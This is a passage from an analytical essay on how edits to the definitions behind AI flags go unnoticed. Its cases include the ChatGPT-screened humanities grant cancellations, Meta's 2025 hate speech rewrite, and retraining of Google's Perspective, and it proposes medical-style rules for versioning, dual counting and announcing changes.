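McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may instead have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and so supplied them. This is possible, but ChatGPT also cleared nine heating and cooling grants, which is evidence against that explanation. The vague question and the subject matter of the humanities could account for most of the flags on their own. Fox could have tested this in an afternoon by running the same descriptions with a written definition of DEI, or with the question "Is the main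 purpose of this project to promote DEI?", and comparing the answers.

The examples in the ruling also can't show how common such errors were, because the judge chose some of them for being absurd. Estimating the error rate would take a random sample of the flags and people to judge them by a written definition.

The flags also mattered less than they seem to. DOGE listed about 420 grants beyond the 1,057 it cancelled as DEI. According to TribLive, Fox and Cavanaugh labelled some of the later additions "wasteful". Adam Wolfson, another NEH official, testified that the two had made clear they also wanted to cut grants that merely didn't fit the new administration's priorities. Since they cancelled about 97% of the grants they considered, a more accurate classifier might have changed the stated reasons more than the outcome.

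### The ruling

On May 7, 2026, McMahon ruled that the cancellations were unlawful on three grounds. They violated the First Amendment because the government had punished grantees for the viewpoint it saw in their work. They also violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. Finally, DOGE had no legal authority to cancel the grants, because Congress had given power over them to the agency's chairperson. The judge permanently barred the administration from terminating the grants (Collins, 2026, *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*, Associated Press).

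The government had defended the cuts as a lawful way to carry out the president's orders and reduce spending, and argued that it doesn't have to pay for every kind of speech. The judge agreed in principle, but replied that Congress had never excluded DEI from the NEH's funding. By law, the NEH must support work on minority cultures and give "particular regard" to underrepresented scholars.

The government also argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and then adopted the answers. The government couldn't name any grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's reason for flagging it. Under oath, Fox had defended the flagging of a documentary about Jewish women's slave labor during the Holocaust. He said the documentary was "inherently related to DEI" because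 it was about marginalized female voices.

This reasoning treats the operator of a classifier as responsible for the definition, even if the operator never wrote one. But the First Amendment restricts only the government, so a private platform that made the same mistake wouldn't face the same claim. The judge also said the coherence of the classifications didn't matter, because the violation was singling out grants for disfavoured ideas. So a careful definition of DEI would have spared the whaling museum, but it wouldn't have made the cancellations legal.

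The government appealed on July 6, 2026, and must comply with the ruling in the meantime, according to ACLS (2026). The Constitutional Accountability Center says the case is before the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit.

ChatGPT's role came out only because the plaintiffs kept pressing. The government first gave the court 27 documents and presented them as the complete record. None mentioned ChatGPT or any criteria for choosing grants. After the judge ordered a fuller search, the government produced about 3,700 more documents.

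### A watch list with a wider mandate

The FBI's Threat Screening Center keeps the US government's terrorist watch list, which contains hundreds of thousands of names. In July 2026 the magazine Reason reported that the FBI had asked companies in March about AI tools for the center. The system would compare new data with existing records, look for similar patterns and predict where to find more relevant information. The FBI says the center needs to automate "time-intensive, repeatable manual tasks" involving large volumes of data. Reason interprets the request as an attempt to predict who might become a terrorist.

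A presidential memorandum of September 2025 on domestic terrorism and political violence, known as NSPM-7, widened the government's description of the threat. It directed security agencies to look at, among other things, "anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism, and anti-Christianity". Its stated aim, which nearly everyone supports, is to counter terrorism and organised violence. Many people who criticise capitalism will never hurt anyone, so a system that treated such opinions as signs of terrorism would produce many false positives when measured against that aim.

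The link between the memorandum and the AI request is uncertain. The request mentions NSPM-7, but a 2017 directive on sharing watch-list information has the same short name, and Reason thinks the request probably refers to that one. The magazine also quotes the center as saying it supports law enforcement under "National Security Presidential Memorandum 7", and takes this as a sign that the center is carrying out the newer memorandum. A request for information comes before any purchase, so it isn't evidence that the FBI has such a system or that one has flagged anybody.

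If the FBI did build the system, a change of definition could take effect without anyone editing the software, because the system would judge new people by their similarity to existing records. If analysts began adding people to the records for their opinions about migration, the system would point to more people like them. Xiaohongshu's case library works in a similar way.

The center may also have a reason to prefer a broad category. In March 2026 the FBI's director, Kash Patel, boasted to Congress of a "double-digit increase in intelligence production" at the center. An agency that presents growing output as success has little incentive to narrow its definition of a threat. This is a reason to watch the definition closely, but much weaker evidence than the sworn testimony in the grants case.

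### Stakes on both sides

Operators can also benefit from narrower definitions. Meta has had fewer posts to remove since it loosened its hate speech rules in 2025, and a bank that defines fraud narrowly may have fewer customers to repay. The same platform can benefit from a narrow definition when it tells advertisers how little hate speech it has, and from a wide one when it tells a regulator how much it removes.

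A company that measures its own product has a stake in how the categories are defined. OpenAI, for example, estimated how many ChatGPT messages show signs of suicidal thinking, using categories it chose itself. A narrower category would have produced a lower estimate, which would have looked better for the company. Outsiders don't have the messages, so they can't check how much the estimate would change under a different definition.

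People with a stake can also be right, as the CDC in effect conceded when it added the three diseases that AIDS activists had asked for. The panel that created "pre-hypertension" in 2003 had members with ties to a median of 12 companies, but it could cite studies linking blood pressure in the normal range to later disease. Those financial ties don't make the studies wrong, and counting ties can't show whether the wider category helped the people it added.

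The way people handle errors is often better evidence of how their interests affect them than where they put the boundary. Someone who wants to apply a category accurately will correct both missed cases and wrong flags. Fox looked for DEI grants that the staff had missed, but he left the staff's own flags alone and refused McDonald's request to drop the ones that made no sense. The medical panels did better than DOGE by this standard, but not well. They argued for their changes openly and gave reasons others could check, but they paid far more attention to missed patients than to the harm of labelling healthy people. The diabetes panel, whose members reported no industry ties, didn't assess the harms rigorously either, so money can't be the whole explanation.

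An auditor could look for the same one-sidedness in an operator's edits. Suppose a platform changed its hate speech prompt ten times in a year and every change lowered the reported count. If each edit were equally likely to raise or lower the count, the chance of this happening would be about 1 in 1,000. But a rule that started far too wide would also need a run of narrowing edits, so the pattern alone wouldn't prove that the platform was acting in its own interest. The auditor would have to read a sample of the posts that each edit removed from the category and check whether the platform had ever looked for the abuse it was missing.

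## Can people outside notice that a definition has changed?

Outsiders rarely see an operator's edits. They usually see the category names, some totals and perhaps a public policy, but not the system prompt, the cutoffs, the labelling guides or the detailed rules that reviewers follow. The prompt used for the humanities grants became public only through a lawsuit.

Even a published policy may differ from the rules in force. The Independent describes the published hate speech policy of Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, as a summary of far more detailed rules that the company usually keeps secret. Either the published text or the company's decisions can therefore change without the other changing.

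### Four explanations for one total

Suppose the imaginary classifier that flagged 18,900 of a million messages flags about 11,800 of the next million. Each row of the table would produce that total.

| What changed | Base rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Right flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The definition became narrower | 0.2% | 90% | 99% | 1,800 | 15% |
| Users wrote less hate speech | 0.2% | 90% | 99% | 1,800 | 15% |
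| The operator raised the cutoff | 1% | 78.2% | 99.6% | 7,820 | 66% |
| A better model replaced the old one | 1% | 90% | 99.72% | 9,000 | 76% |

If the operator also published its precision, a reader could tell the first two rows from the last two, but could not tell apart the rows within each pair. In practice, several of these things often change at once, as they did at Meta.

### Meta's rewrite of January 2025

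On January 7, 2025, Meta renamed its hate speech policy "Hateful Conduct" and rewrote much of it. Meta announced the change and published a log of the edits. Schneider (2025) also recorded it in *Meta removes many hate speech protections* for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to platforms' terms.

The log in Meta's *Hateful Conduct* shows what the policy no longer covers. Meta deleted bans on saying that a protected group doesn't or shouldn't exist, on calling transgender people "it", and on comparing women to household objects. It also deleted bans on statements such as "I hate" or "I don't like" about a protected group, and on claims that one sex is superior to the other. Meta still bans unsupported claims about inherent differences in intelligence. New exemptions allow users to call people mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation, and to argue for keeping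 women out of military, police and teaching jobs.

Some rules that look new in Meta's public text were already in use. The new text allows calls to exclude people from sports and bathrooms on the basis of sex or gender. But the Oversight Board's *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2025) shows that Meta's unpublished guidance already allowed such calls about sports. It also allowed them about bathrooms, but only when a specialist team reviewed the post. After January, ordinary reviewers had to leave up the posts about bathrooms too. Someone comparing the two public texts would see two new exemptions, but couldn't tell that only the one for bathrooms changed what ordinary reviewers did.

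The opposite happened with "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr". Meta used to presume that the word broke its rules whenever a user applied it to someone on its list of dangerous people. In its report on the second half of 2025, Meta said it had finished changing the internal guidance but was still working on the public text. An archive of public policies would not have shown that change.

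### Fewer removals and fewer mistakes

Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first figures after the rewrite. Meta had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States since the last quarter of 2024 and was removing less content in many policy areas. According to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*, removals fell by as much as 50%, and Meta took down 3.4 million hateful posts on Facebook and Instagram in the first quarter of 2025.

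The new definition was only one possible cause. Meta had also raised the cutoffs of its automated systems, switched some of them off, added layers of review, and begun to rely more on user reports for less serious violations. The total for hateful posts reflects all these changes and any change in what people wrote.

A platform can halve its mistakes without making more accurate decisions. If it removes 1,000 posts and 15% of the removals are wrong, it makes 150 mistakes. If it then removes 500 posts with the same error rate, it makes 75. SMEX, a digital rights organisation based in Lebanon, similarly argued that the improvement was a byproduct of looking for fewer violations.

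Later figures suggest that some of the improvement was real. Meta estimated that one or two in ten of its removals in December 2024 were mistakes, which implies a precision of 80% to 90%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put global precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. By mid-2026, it was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*. The early estimate was rough and may not cover the same removals, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The higher cutoffs are a more likely cause than the rewrite, since a narrower definition by itself tends to lower precision. But higher cutoffs also usually let more violations through, which precision doesn't measure.

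### Why prevalence misses the effect

Meta's main measure of the violations it fails to catch is *prevalence*, the estimated share of all views that go to content that breaks its rules. Meta bases this estimate on a sample of viewed posts that reviewers label. It reported that prevalence stayed largely unchanged in early 2025 for most kinds of violation, with small increases on Facebook for bullying and for violent content. But a post that the new policy allows no longer counts toward prevalence as a violation, however many people see it.

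The table uses invented numbers to show how much this could hide.

| Views per million | Before the rewrite | After the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that both policies ban | 150 | 140 |
| Posts that only the old policy bans | 50 | 300 |
| Reported prevalence | 0.020% | 0.014% |
| Prevalence under the old policy | 0.020% | 0.044% |

The second row grows because the posts that the platform no longer removes keep collecting views, and because users may write more of them once they are allowed. Reported prevalence falls by 30%, while views of posts that the old policy banned more than double. The real effect of Meta's rewrite may have been much smaller, or close to zero, but the published prevalence would be about the same either way.

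Meta could find out by counting violations under both the old and new rules. Its reviewers already label a sample of posts, so they could also record whether each post breaks a deleted rule.

The prevalence figures have also changed for other reasons. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram to better measurement and says that views of such content didn't increase. In the third quarter, new training for reviewers changed how they labelled the samples, which accounted for most of the reported increases in nudity, violent content and bullying. In March 2026, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that AI tools would help measure prevalence from the next reports onwards. Meta disclosed these changes, but its summaries don't include the figures the old methods would have produced.

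The March report also has a short note near the end about another change of definition. Meta would remove content about QAnon, a conspiracy movement, and Antifa, a loose anti-fascist movement, when it also contained signs of a threat. Part of this enforcement would move to the policy on violence and incitement. Some removals could therefore shift from one category to another, and a reader who looked only at the charts wouldn't know why.

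### Meta's case and the Oversight Board's reply

Meta makes two arguments for the January changes. It argues first that the old policy banned too much legitimate debate. Meta's *Human rights report* (2026), published in August, says the rewrite allows more discussion of subjects in "mainstream discourse", such as immigration and gender, and presents the change as a response to the risk that Meta's own moderation limits free expression. Meta also argues that it was making too many mistakes, so it now generally requires much more confidence before removing a post.

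These arguments concern different kinds of false positive. In one or two removals in ten, the post may not have broken the rules as written. Better classifiers and higher cutoffs can reduce these mistakes without any change to the policy. The complaint about legitimate debate concerns posts that did break the old rules but, in Meta's view, shouldn't have counted as hateful. A lower error rate is no evidence for or against that view. To judge it, outsiders would need to see a sample of the posts that the rewrite newly allows.

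The Oversight Board, an independent body that rules on disputed moderation decisions at Meta, published its first decisions on the new policy in April 2025. Two concerned videos that referred to a transgender woman and a transgender girl as male. The whole Board agreed that neither post broke the new hateful conduct policy, and a majority thought neither had broken the old one. A minority thought both had, partly under the deleted rule against denying a group's existence. The members knew about Meta's internal guidance and still disagreed about what the old rule covered, so applying an old definition to new posts also requires agreement on how to read it.

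In *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, the Oversight Board criticised Meta for announcing the changes "hastily" and for not saying publicly what human rights checks it had made beforehand. It asked Meta to assess the effects on immigrants and LGBTQIA+ people, among others, and to report on its progress every six months. It also wanted the word "transgenderism" removed from the policy because it thought rules should use neutral language.

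The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that defended the rewrite, complained that the Board had looked for possible harms instead of supporting a policy that allows more speech.

In its report on the second half of 2025, Meta says it assessed the risks before January 7 and considered other safeguards, such as user reports and its remaining policies. It was still "assessing feasibility" for both the impact assessment and the change of wording. The policy still contained "transgenderism" in November 2026. The Board had asked for "robust data and analysis" on whether Meta's safeguards work, which might have given outsiders some of the evidence missing from the prevalence figures.

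### The European Union's records

The EU's Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest online platforms to send the European Commission a record of each decision to remove or restrict content in the EU. The Commission publishes these records in a database. Each record gives the kind of restriction, a broad category, the dates and a short explanation. It also shows whether the platform relied on the law or on its own terms, and whether software found the content or made the decision. The records don't include the content itself.

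*The DSA's Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2025) examined the 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days, and compared them with the platforms' own transparency reports. Much of the data was inconsistent, especially for X. The platforms only partly followed the database's structure, which didn't always suit what they had to report.

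More consistent records would still not reveal most changes of definition. If a platform narrows a category, the posts it stops removing produce no records. If it widens one, new records appear, but people who can't see the posts can't check whether the old rule would have covered them. A short explanation that cites "hateful conduct" may keep the same wording while the internal guidance behind it changes.

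The records are more useful for finding when a definition may have changed. A sudden drop in one category on one platform, with no similar drop elsewhere, would give a researcher a reason to compare archived copies of the policy and ask the company what happened. A changed cutoff could produce the same drop, so the researcher would still need an answer from the company or a test of the system.

### Submitting the same items again

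An outsider can send a system the same items at intervals and compare the results. Because the items stay the same, if the answers change by more than the system's ordinary randomness, something in the system has changed.

The best-known case is Perspective, a free Google service that scores how toxic a text is. Many researchers used its scores to compare language models, and some reused scores that others had published. But Google kept retraining the model behind the service. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon and colleagues (2023) used a newer version to rescore the same text from the models in HELM, a widely used benchmark, and the ranking of the models changed. A researcher who compared a new model's scores with an older model's published ones could therefore have credited the new model with an improvement that came from a change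 in Perspective.

Rescoring showed that the system had changed, but the scores alone couldn't show why. A chosen set of items can narrow down the cause. To test for Meta's bathroom exemption, for example, a researcher could collect 50 posts calling for transgender women to be kept out of women's bathrooms and 50 similar posts calling for them to be kept out of shops, a demand the policy still bans. If the platform stopped removing only the first group, the likely cause would be a new rule. If it removed fewer posts from both groups, a higher cutoff would be more likely.

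A random set of test posts would often miss an edit that affects few decisions. Suppose a new exemption changes the decision on 2 posts in every 1,000. A random set of 1,000 posts would have a 13.5% chance (0.998^1,000) of containing none of them, and one or two changed decisions would be hard to distinguish from random variation. Testers therefore have to guess in advance which rules an operator might change.

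They also have to run the same test before and after the change. In January and February 2026, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, reported 150 accounts and 103 posts to Instagram as hateful or extremist. Instagram removed 7% of them, according to Israel National News. That rate is low, but we can't tell whether the rewrite lowered it without results from the same test before January 2025. The ADL also chose the items using its own judgment of what broke the rules, and it had an interest in the outcome because it published the results with an affiliate, JLens, ahead of a Meta shareholder vote.

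Repeating a test is harder on a social network than with a scoring service. The tester has to publish abusive posts or report other people's, and can't report a post again once the platform has removed it. If the tester posts a copy, the platform may recognise it or suspend the account. Outsiders have no lawful way to submit test items to a private system, such as a bank's fraud filter or a security agency's watch list.

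Operators can also end the access that outside tests depend on. Google has announced that it will shut down Perspective at the end of 2026, after which nobody will be able to rescore old texts with it. Researchers who saved the texts, scores and dates will still have a record of past changes, but they won't be able to add to it.

If an operator learns which items are in the test set, it can make sure those items get the right answers while the rest of the system changes. This can also happen by accident if a published set ends up in a model's training data. Testers can keep the set secret, but an operator may still recognise items that arrive every month from the same account. Testers can make the items harder to recognise by replacing some each time, but they need to keep enough old ones to compare one test with the next.

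## Which rules would have caught the known failures?

Outsiders can rarely tell from published figures that a definition has changed, so operators would have to follow rules whenever they change one. Medicine has a checklist for this purpose that they could adapt.

### The medical checklist

In 2017 a working group of 13 people, including Allen Frances, published a checklist for panels that want to change the definition of a disease. No such guidance existed before, according to *Guidance for modifying the definition of diseases* (Doust, Vandvik and colleagues). The group found 12 possible issues in earlier research and settled on eight items after rounds of feedback and a one-day meeting. The table pairs each item with the closest question for an AI flag.

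| Checklist item | Question about a disease | Question about an AI flag |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | What exactly is different? | Which words changed in the prompt, policy or guide? |
| Number affected | How many more or fewer people will have the disease? | How many items does each version flag? |
| Trigger | Why consider a change now? | What complaint or failure led to the edit? |
| Prognostic ability | Which version better predicts outcomes that matter? | Which version's flags better fit the category's purpose? |
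| Precision and accuracy | Would doctors reach the same answer twice? | Would the model and the reviewers? |
| Benefit | What do the added patients gain? | Which real cases does only the new version catch? |
| Harm | What do the added patients lose? | Whom does only the new version flag wrongly, and what happens to them? |
| Net benefit | Is the gain worth the harm? | Is the gain worth the harm? |

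"Precision" in the fifth item means that repeated assessments agree, not the share of flags that are correct.

The most detailed test of the checklist concerns attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). DSM-IV required some symptoms that caused impairment before age 7. DSM-5 requires several symptoms before age 12, but they need not have caused impairment by then. The DSM-5 committee forecast a "negligible" rise in diagnoses. *A review of changes to the attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder age of onset* (Sanders, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) found that this forecast came from a single study of 2,322 British twins, in which 66 children met the criteria with symptoms before age 7 and the higher age limit added two more. Nobody had measured the effect of dropping the impairment requirement, or studied what happened to children who qualified only under the new rule. The document that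 gave the committee's reasons had also disappeared from the American Psychiatric Association's website.

Bell and colleagues used the checklist to assess the lower blood pressure cutoff of 2017. They concluded that some people at high risk would benefit but that most of the newly diagnosed could only be harmed, according to *Reforming disease definitions* (Moynihan, Brodersen and colleagues, 2019).

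Both reviews came after the panels had made their decisions, and Jenny Doust and Paul Glasziou, who helped write the checklist, worked on both. The reviews show that the checklist can reveal gaps in a panel's evidence, but they don't show that it changes what panels do. Doust and colleagues had illustrated the checklist with a proposed change to the definition of gestational diabetes and asked panels to try it. Tikkinen, Halme and colleagues write in *The Impact of Definitions of Disease on Overdiagnosis* (2025) that wider criteria for that condition doubled its prevalence without improving the health of mothers or babies, and that panels still often widen definitions.

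A related proposal, *Proposed framework for unifying disease definitions in guideline development* (Kawtharany, Azzam and colleagues, 2025), deals with organisations that define the same disease differently. Under this framework, panels would agree on one definition before they start writing a guideline. A similar step could have helped Cisco with its three conflicting accounts of harassment.

The checklist was written for changes to a formal definition. *Potential consequences of changing disease classifications* points out that a disease can also change when doctors adopt a new test or silently shift the threshold they apply. Autism may be an example of a shifted threshold. *Widening Disease Definitions* reports that the share of American eight-year-olds with a diagnosis rose from 0.67% in 2000 to 1.85% in 2016, while the difference in symptoms between autistic children and a control group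 shrank. DSM-5 appeared during those years, so the change in the formal definition may explain part of the rise. The equivalent changes to an AI system are replacing the model and moving the cutoff.

### Seven rules for AI flags

Adapted to AI flags, the checklist gives roughly these rules:

1. Each definition has a version number, a date and a named owner, and the system stores the version with every flag.
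2. The owner writes down the reason for each change.
3. Before launch, the operator runs the old and new definitions on the same items.
4. The operator publishes the counts and the precision of both versions, with reviewers judging all the flags by the same standard.
5. People with no stake in the result review a random sample of the items whose label changed.
6. The operator tells the people affected, and readers of its figures, about the change.
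7. Someone reviews the definition by a fixed date, even if nobody has complained.

An operator should follow the same steps when it changes the model, the cutoff or the reviewers' guidance. The fifth rule has to cover items that lose their flag as well as items that gain one. Otherwise, a platform could quietly exempt abuse.

People who want operators to control their own definitions could accept the first two rules, which require records but let the operator make any edit. The third, fourth and sixth rules put open change into practice. People who prefer to leave definitions alone would add a stricter rule against changing a definition without strong evidence that the change will help.

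Reviewers with no stake are hard to find. Moynihan, Henry and Moons (2014), in *Using Evidence to Combat Overdiagnosis and Overtreatment*, wanted panel members to be free of reputational conflicts as well as financial ones. On a platform, that would exclude the policy team that wrote the rule. It might also exclude members of the group under attack, who often understand a slur best. Moynihan, Brodersen and colleagues suggest that panels hear evidence from specialists with conflicts but don't give them seats. A platform could similarly ask members of the group to explain the posts and let others decide.

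### What AI developers let operators redefine

Operators that use a commercial model also have to follow the rules of the company that made it. OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec, which it revised in October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). OpenAI's own rules come first, then the instructions of the developer who builds on the model, then the user's. The previous version (OpenAI, 2025) gave developers "broad latitude". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged and the red lines identical.

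A definition in a moderation prompt is a developer's instruction, so an operator may redefine hate speech or fraud almost as it likes, but it isn't allowed to override OpenAI's fixed rules. For example, a forum could tell its filter to ignore posts about building weapons, but it couldn't make the model help build a biological weapon by defining the request as harmless.

The red lines also forbid using the models for persecution, mass surveillance or "targeted or scaled exclusion". An agency that flagged critics of capitalism as extremists might violate them. But if the model receives one message at a time with a yes-or-no question, its input may not show what the agency will do with the answers. OpenAI acknowledges that when developers build their own applications, the model can't determine whether there is a separate end user.

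OpenAI expects competition to discourage developers from setting overly restrictive rules, because customers can switch to another product. That may work for a chatbot, but a museum director seeking a government grant can't switch to another government. OpenAI promises to explain the important rules behind ChatGPT's behaviour to its users. It encourages other developers to do the same but doesn't require it, so the Model Spec doesn't oblige an operator to announce a new definition.

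Even the fixed rules don't guarantee that models will follow them. OpenAI concedes that its current models "do not yet fully reflect" its Model Spec, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

OpenAI's separate usage policies, revised in October 2025, forbid customers from automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as law enforcement and essential government services without human review. Human review did little to protect the humanities grants, because the reviewers, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, wanted to cancel them.

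Anthropic has similar rules for its Claude models. Under Claude's constitution, published in January 2026, operators can adjust and restrict Claude's default behaviour, and Claude should follow unusual instructions if they plausibly have a legitimate business reason. Operators may not turn Claude against the basic interests of the users it is talking to. But people who write flagged posts usually aren't among those users, because the operator sends Claude their posts as material to classify. Anthropic's usage policy protects some of these people by barring customers from using Claude to identify content for a government to censor.

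A company that runs its own model can watch for violations and close a customer's account, but it can do neither once someone has downloaded the weights. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard under the Apache 2.0 licence, which puts no limits on the definitions an operator writes, and other people can retrain the model to remove any limits it learned. In Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commenter named Michael Roe argues that open models have made most of the Model Spec irrelevant. Mowshowitz disagrees, partly because companies still want models that developers and users can safely build on. That is a good reason to have a Model Spec, but the spec gives OpenAI no control over an operator who runs the model on their own computers.

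### What the law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring notice. Platforms must describe their moderation policies and tools in their terms, including any automated decisions, and tell users about significant changes to those terms. When a platform removes or restricts a post, it must normally tell the author why, which law or term the post broke, and whether it used automated tools. Users of all but the smallest platforms can complain, and the platform may not leave the decision on a complaint entirely to software.

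The same act requires regular reports on moderation, though small companies are generally exempt. The reports must include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools, which covers part of the fourth rule. But a platform can calculate the error rate under its current definition alone, so widening the definition may still make the system look better. The act doesn't specifically require platforms to run the old and new definitions on the same posts.

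The rules also leave a gap for unpublished guidance. YouTube raised its limit for videos "in the public interest" only in training material for moderators, and a platform could argue that such a change doesn't alter its terms. The largest platforms must also assess the risks their services pose to society and pay for independent audits every year. An auditor could therefore ask about internal guidance, but would have to know what to look for.

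The EU's AI Act puts stricter duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that detects cheating in exams. Providers must document how accurate these systems are, and people can ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them. They would apply to few of the flags discussed so far, because ordinary content moderation isn't on the high-risk list, the entry on credit scoring excludes tools for detecting financial fraud, and the act doesn't cover systems used only for national security.

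A provider would also have to reassess a high-risk system if an edit counted as a "substantial modification". Changing one sentence in an exam-cheating prompt might qualify if it changed what the system does in ways that weren't planned for in the original assessment, but the provider has an incentive to conclude that the edit doesn't qualify.

### The rules against the cases

The next table applies the rules to nine failures. "Caught" means following the rule would probably have exposed the problem in time to correct it or warn people. "Delayed" means the problem would probably still have occurred, but later. The column for records covers the first two rules, and the column for both counts covers the third and fourth.

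| Failure | No change without strong evidence | Records | Both counts | Independent review | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube raised its limit without an announcement | Delayed | Missed | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Meta's prevalence figures couldn't show the effect of its rewrite | Delayed | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| ChatGPT flagged humanities grants without a definition of DEI | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
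| Evaluators misread "or behaviors" in DSM-IV | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| DSM-5 dropped impairment before a set age from ADHD | Caught | Missed | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Brazil's first microcephaly rule covered a fifth of healthy babies | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Changing definitions made COVID-19 seem to spread faster in China | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
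| German offices adopted a new hepatitis B rule at different times | Delayed | Caught | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Google retrained Perspective, which changed its toxicity scores | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Publishing both counts would have caught six of the nine failures, more than any other rule. Adding the notice rule would bring the total to seven, and no other rule would have caught either of the remaining two. The cases aren't a random sample, and several of the marks are debatable. For example, independent review isn't marked as catching the failure in Meta's rewrite, because the failure listed is the missing measurement. But reviewers could have judged whether the newly allowed posts were hateful, which a count can't show.

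Keeping records would have caught only two of the known failures by itself. But the other rules depend on it, because an operator that has overwritten its old prompt can't count flags under both the old and new definitions.

The strict rule against change would have kept China's narrow first definition of COVID-19. Case numbers would have been easier to compare, but doctors would have gone on missing most infections. A rule requiring notice of changes would have let the definition broaden while warning readers about it. Readers would still have had to estimate how much the change affected the case numbers, because too few early patients had been tested to count cases under both definitions.

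In the grants case, the rules that catch the failure would have worked only if someone could have made Fox and Cavanaugh follow them, and the agency's own chairman couldn't. Even with correct flags, the two might have cancelled many of the same grants for other reasons.

The words "or behaviors" passed all the DSM-IV team's safeguards. The damage came from how courts used the words, which no trial on patients would have covered. A review date would have helped more, by giving the manual's editors a reason to check how people were using the words long before the next edition. It could also have caught the failure of the 1987 AIDS definition, which missed more patients as treatment improved. That failure isn't in the table because nobody had edited the definition.

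None of the rules would have caught the Perspective failure if they applied only to edits of the definition. If they also covered changes to the model, Google would have had to score the same texts with both versions of the model, and the researchers who relied on old scores would have known to recalculate them.

### What the rules would cost

The most obvious drawback of these rules is the time they take, mainly for human review. If an operator samples 400 of the posts that only the new version flags, it can estimate the share flagged correctly to within about five percentage points. If three people each spend a minute judging each post, the work takes 20 hours in total. A large platform could easily spare that time, but a volunteer-run forum might not be able to.

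When a new kind of abuse is spreading, even two days may be too long to wait. An operator could launch the new definition immediately, mark its figures as provisional and finish the review within, say, two weeks. The operator would need to limit how often it did this, or it might start treating every edit as an emergency.

Announcing a rule change also helps people who want to evade flags. If YouTube had announced its new limit, some users could have kept the rule-breaking part of a video just under half. A bank that published its exact fraud rule would show criminals how to avoid it. Operators could instead announce which category changed and how much the count changed, and show the full text only to an auditor. This compromise is reasonable for fraud but less so for hate speech, because people can't follow or dispute a rule they haven't seen.

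The reviewers would gain power too. Moynihan, Brodersen and colleagues want family doctors to lead the panels that define diseases, partly because family doctors see how specialists' definitions turn healthy people into patients. They may be right about the specialists, but 12 of the paper's 13 authors are family doctors, so their plan would shift power to their own profession. They acknowledge that the plan doesn't yet have a mature evidence base.

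On a platform, whoever chooses the reviewers could decide what counts as hate speech. Members of Meta's Oversight Board disagreed about whether the same two videos broke the old policy, which shows how much the choice of reviewers can matter. The operator could draw reviewers at random from a large pool and publish how often they disagree. It could also limit them to judging sampled posts, so that they can report that a new rule flags the wrong people but can't write the next rule.
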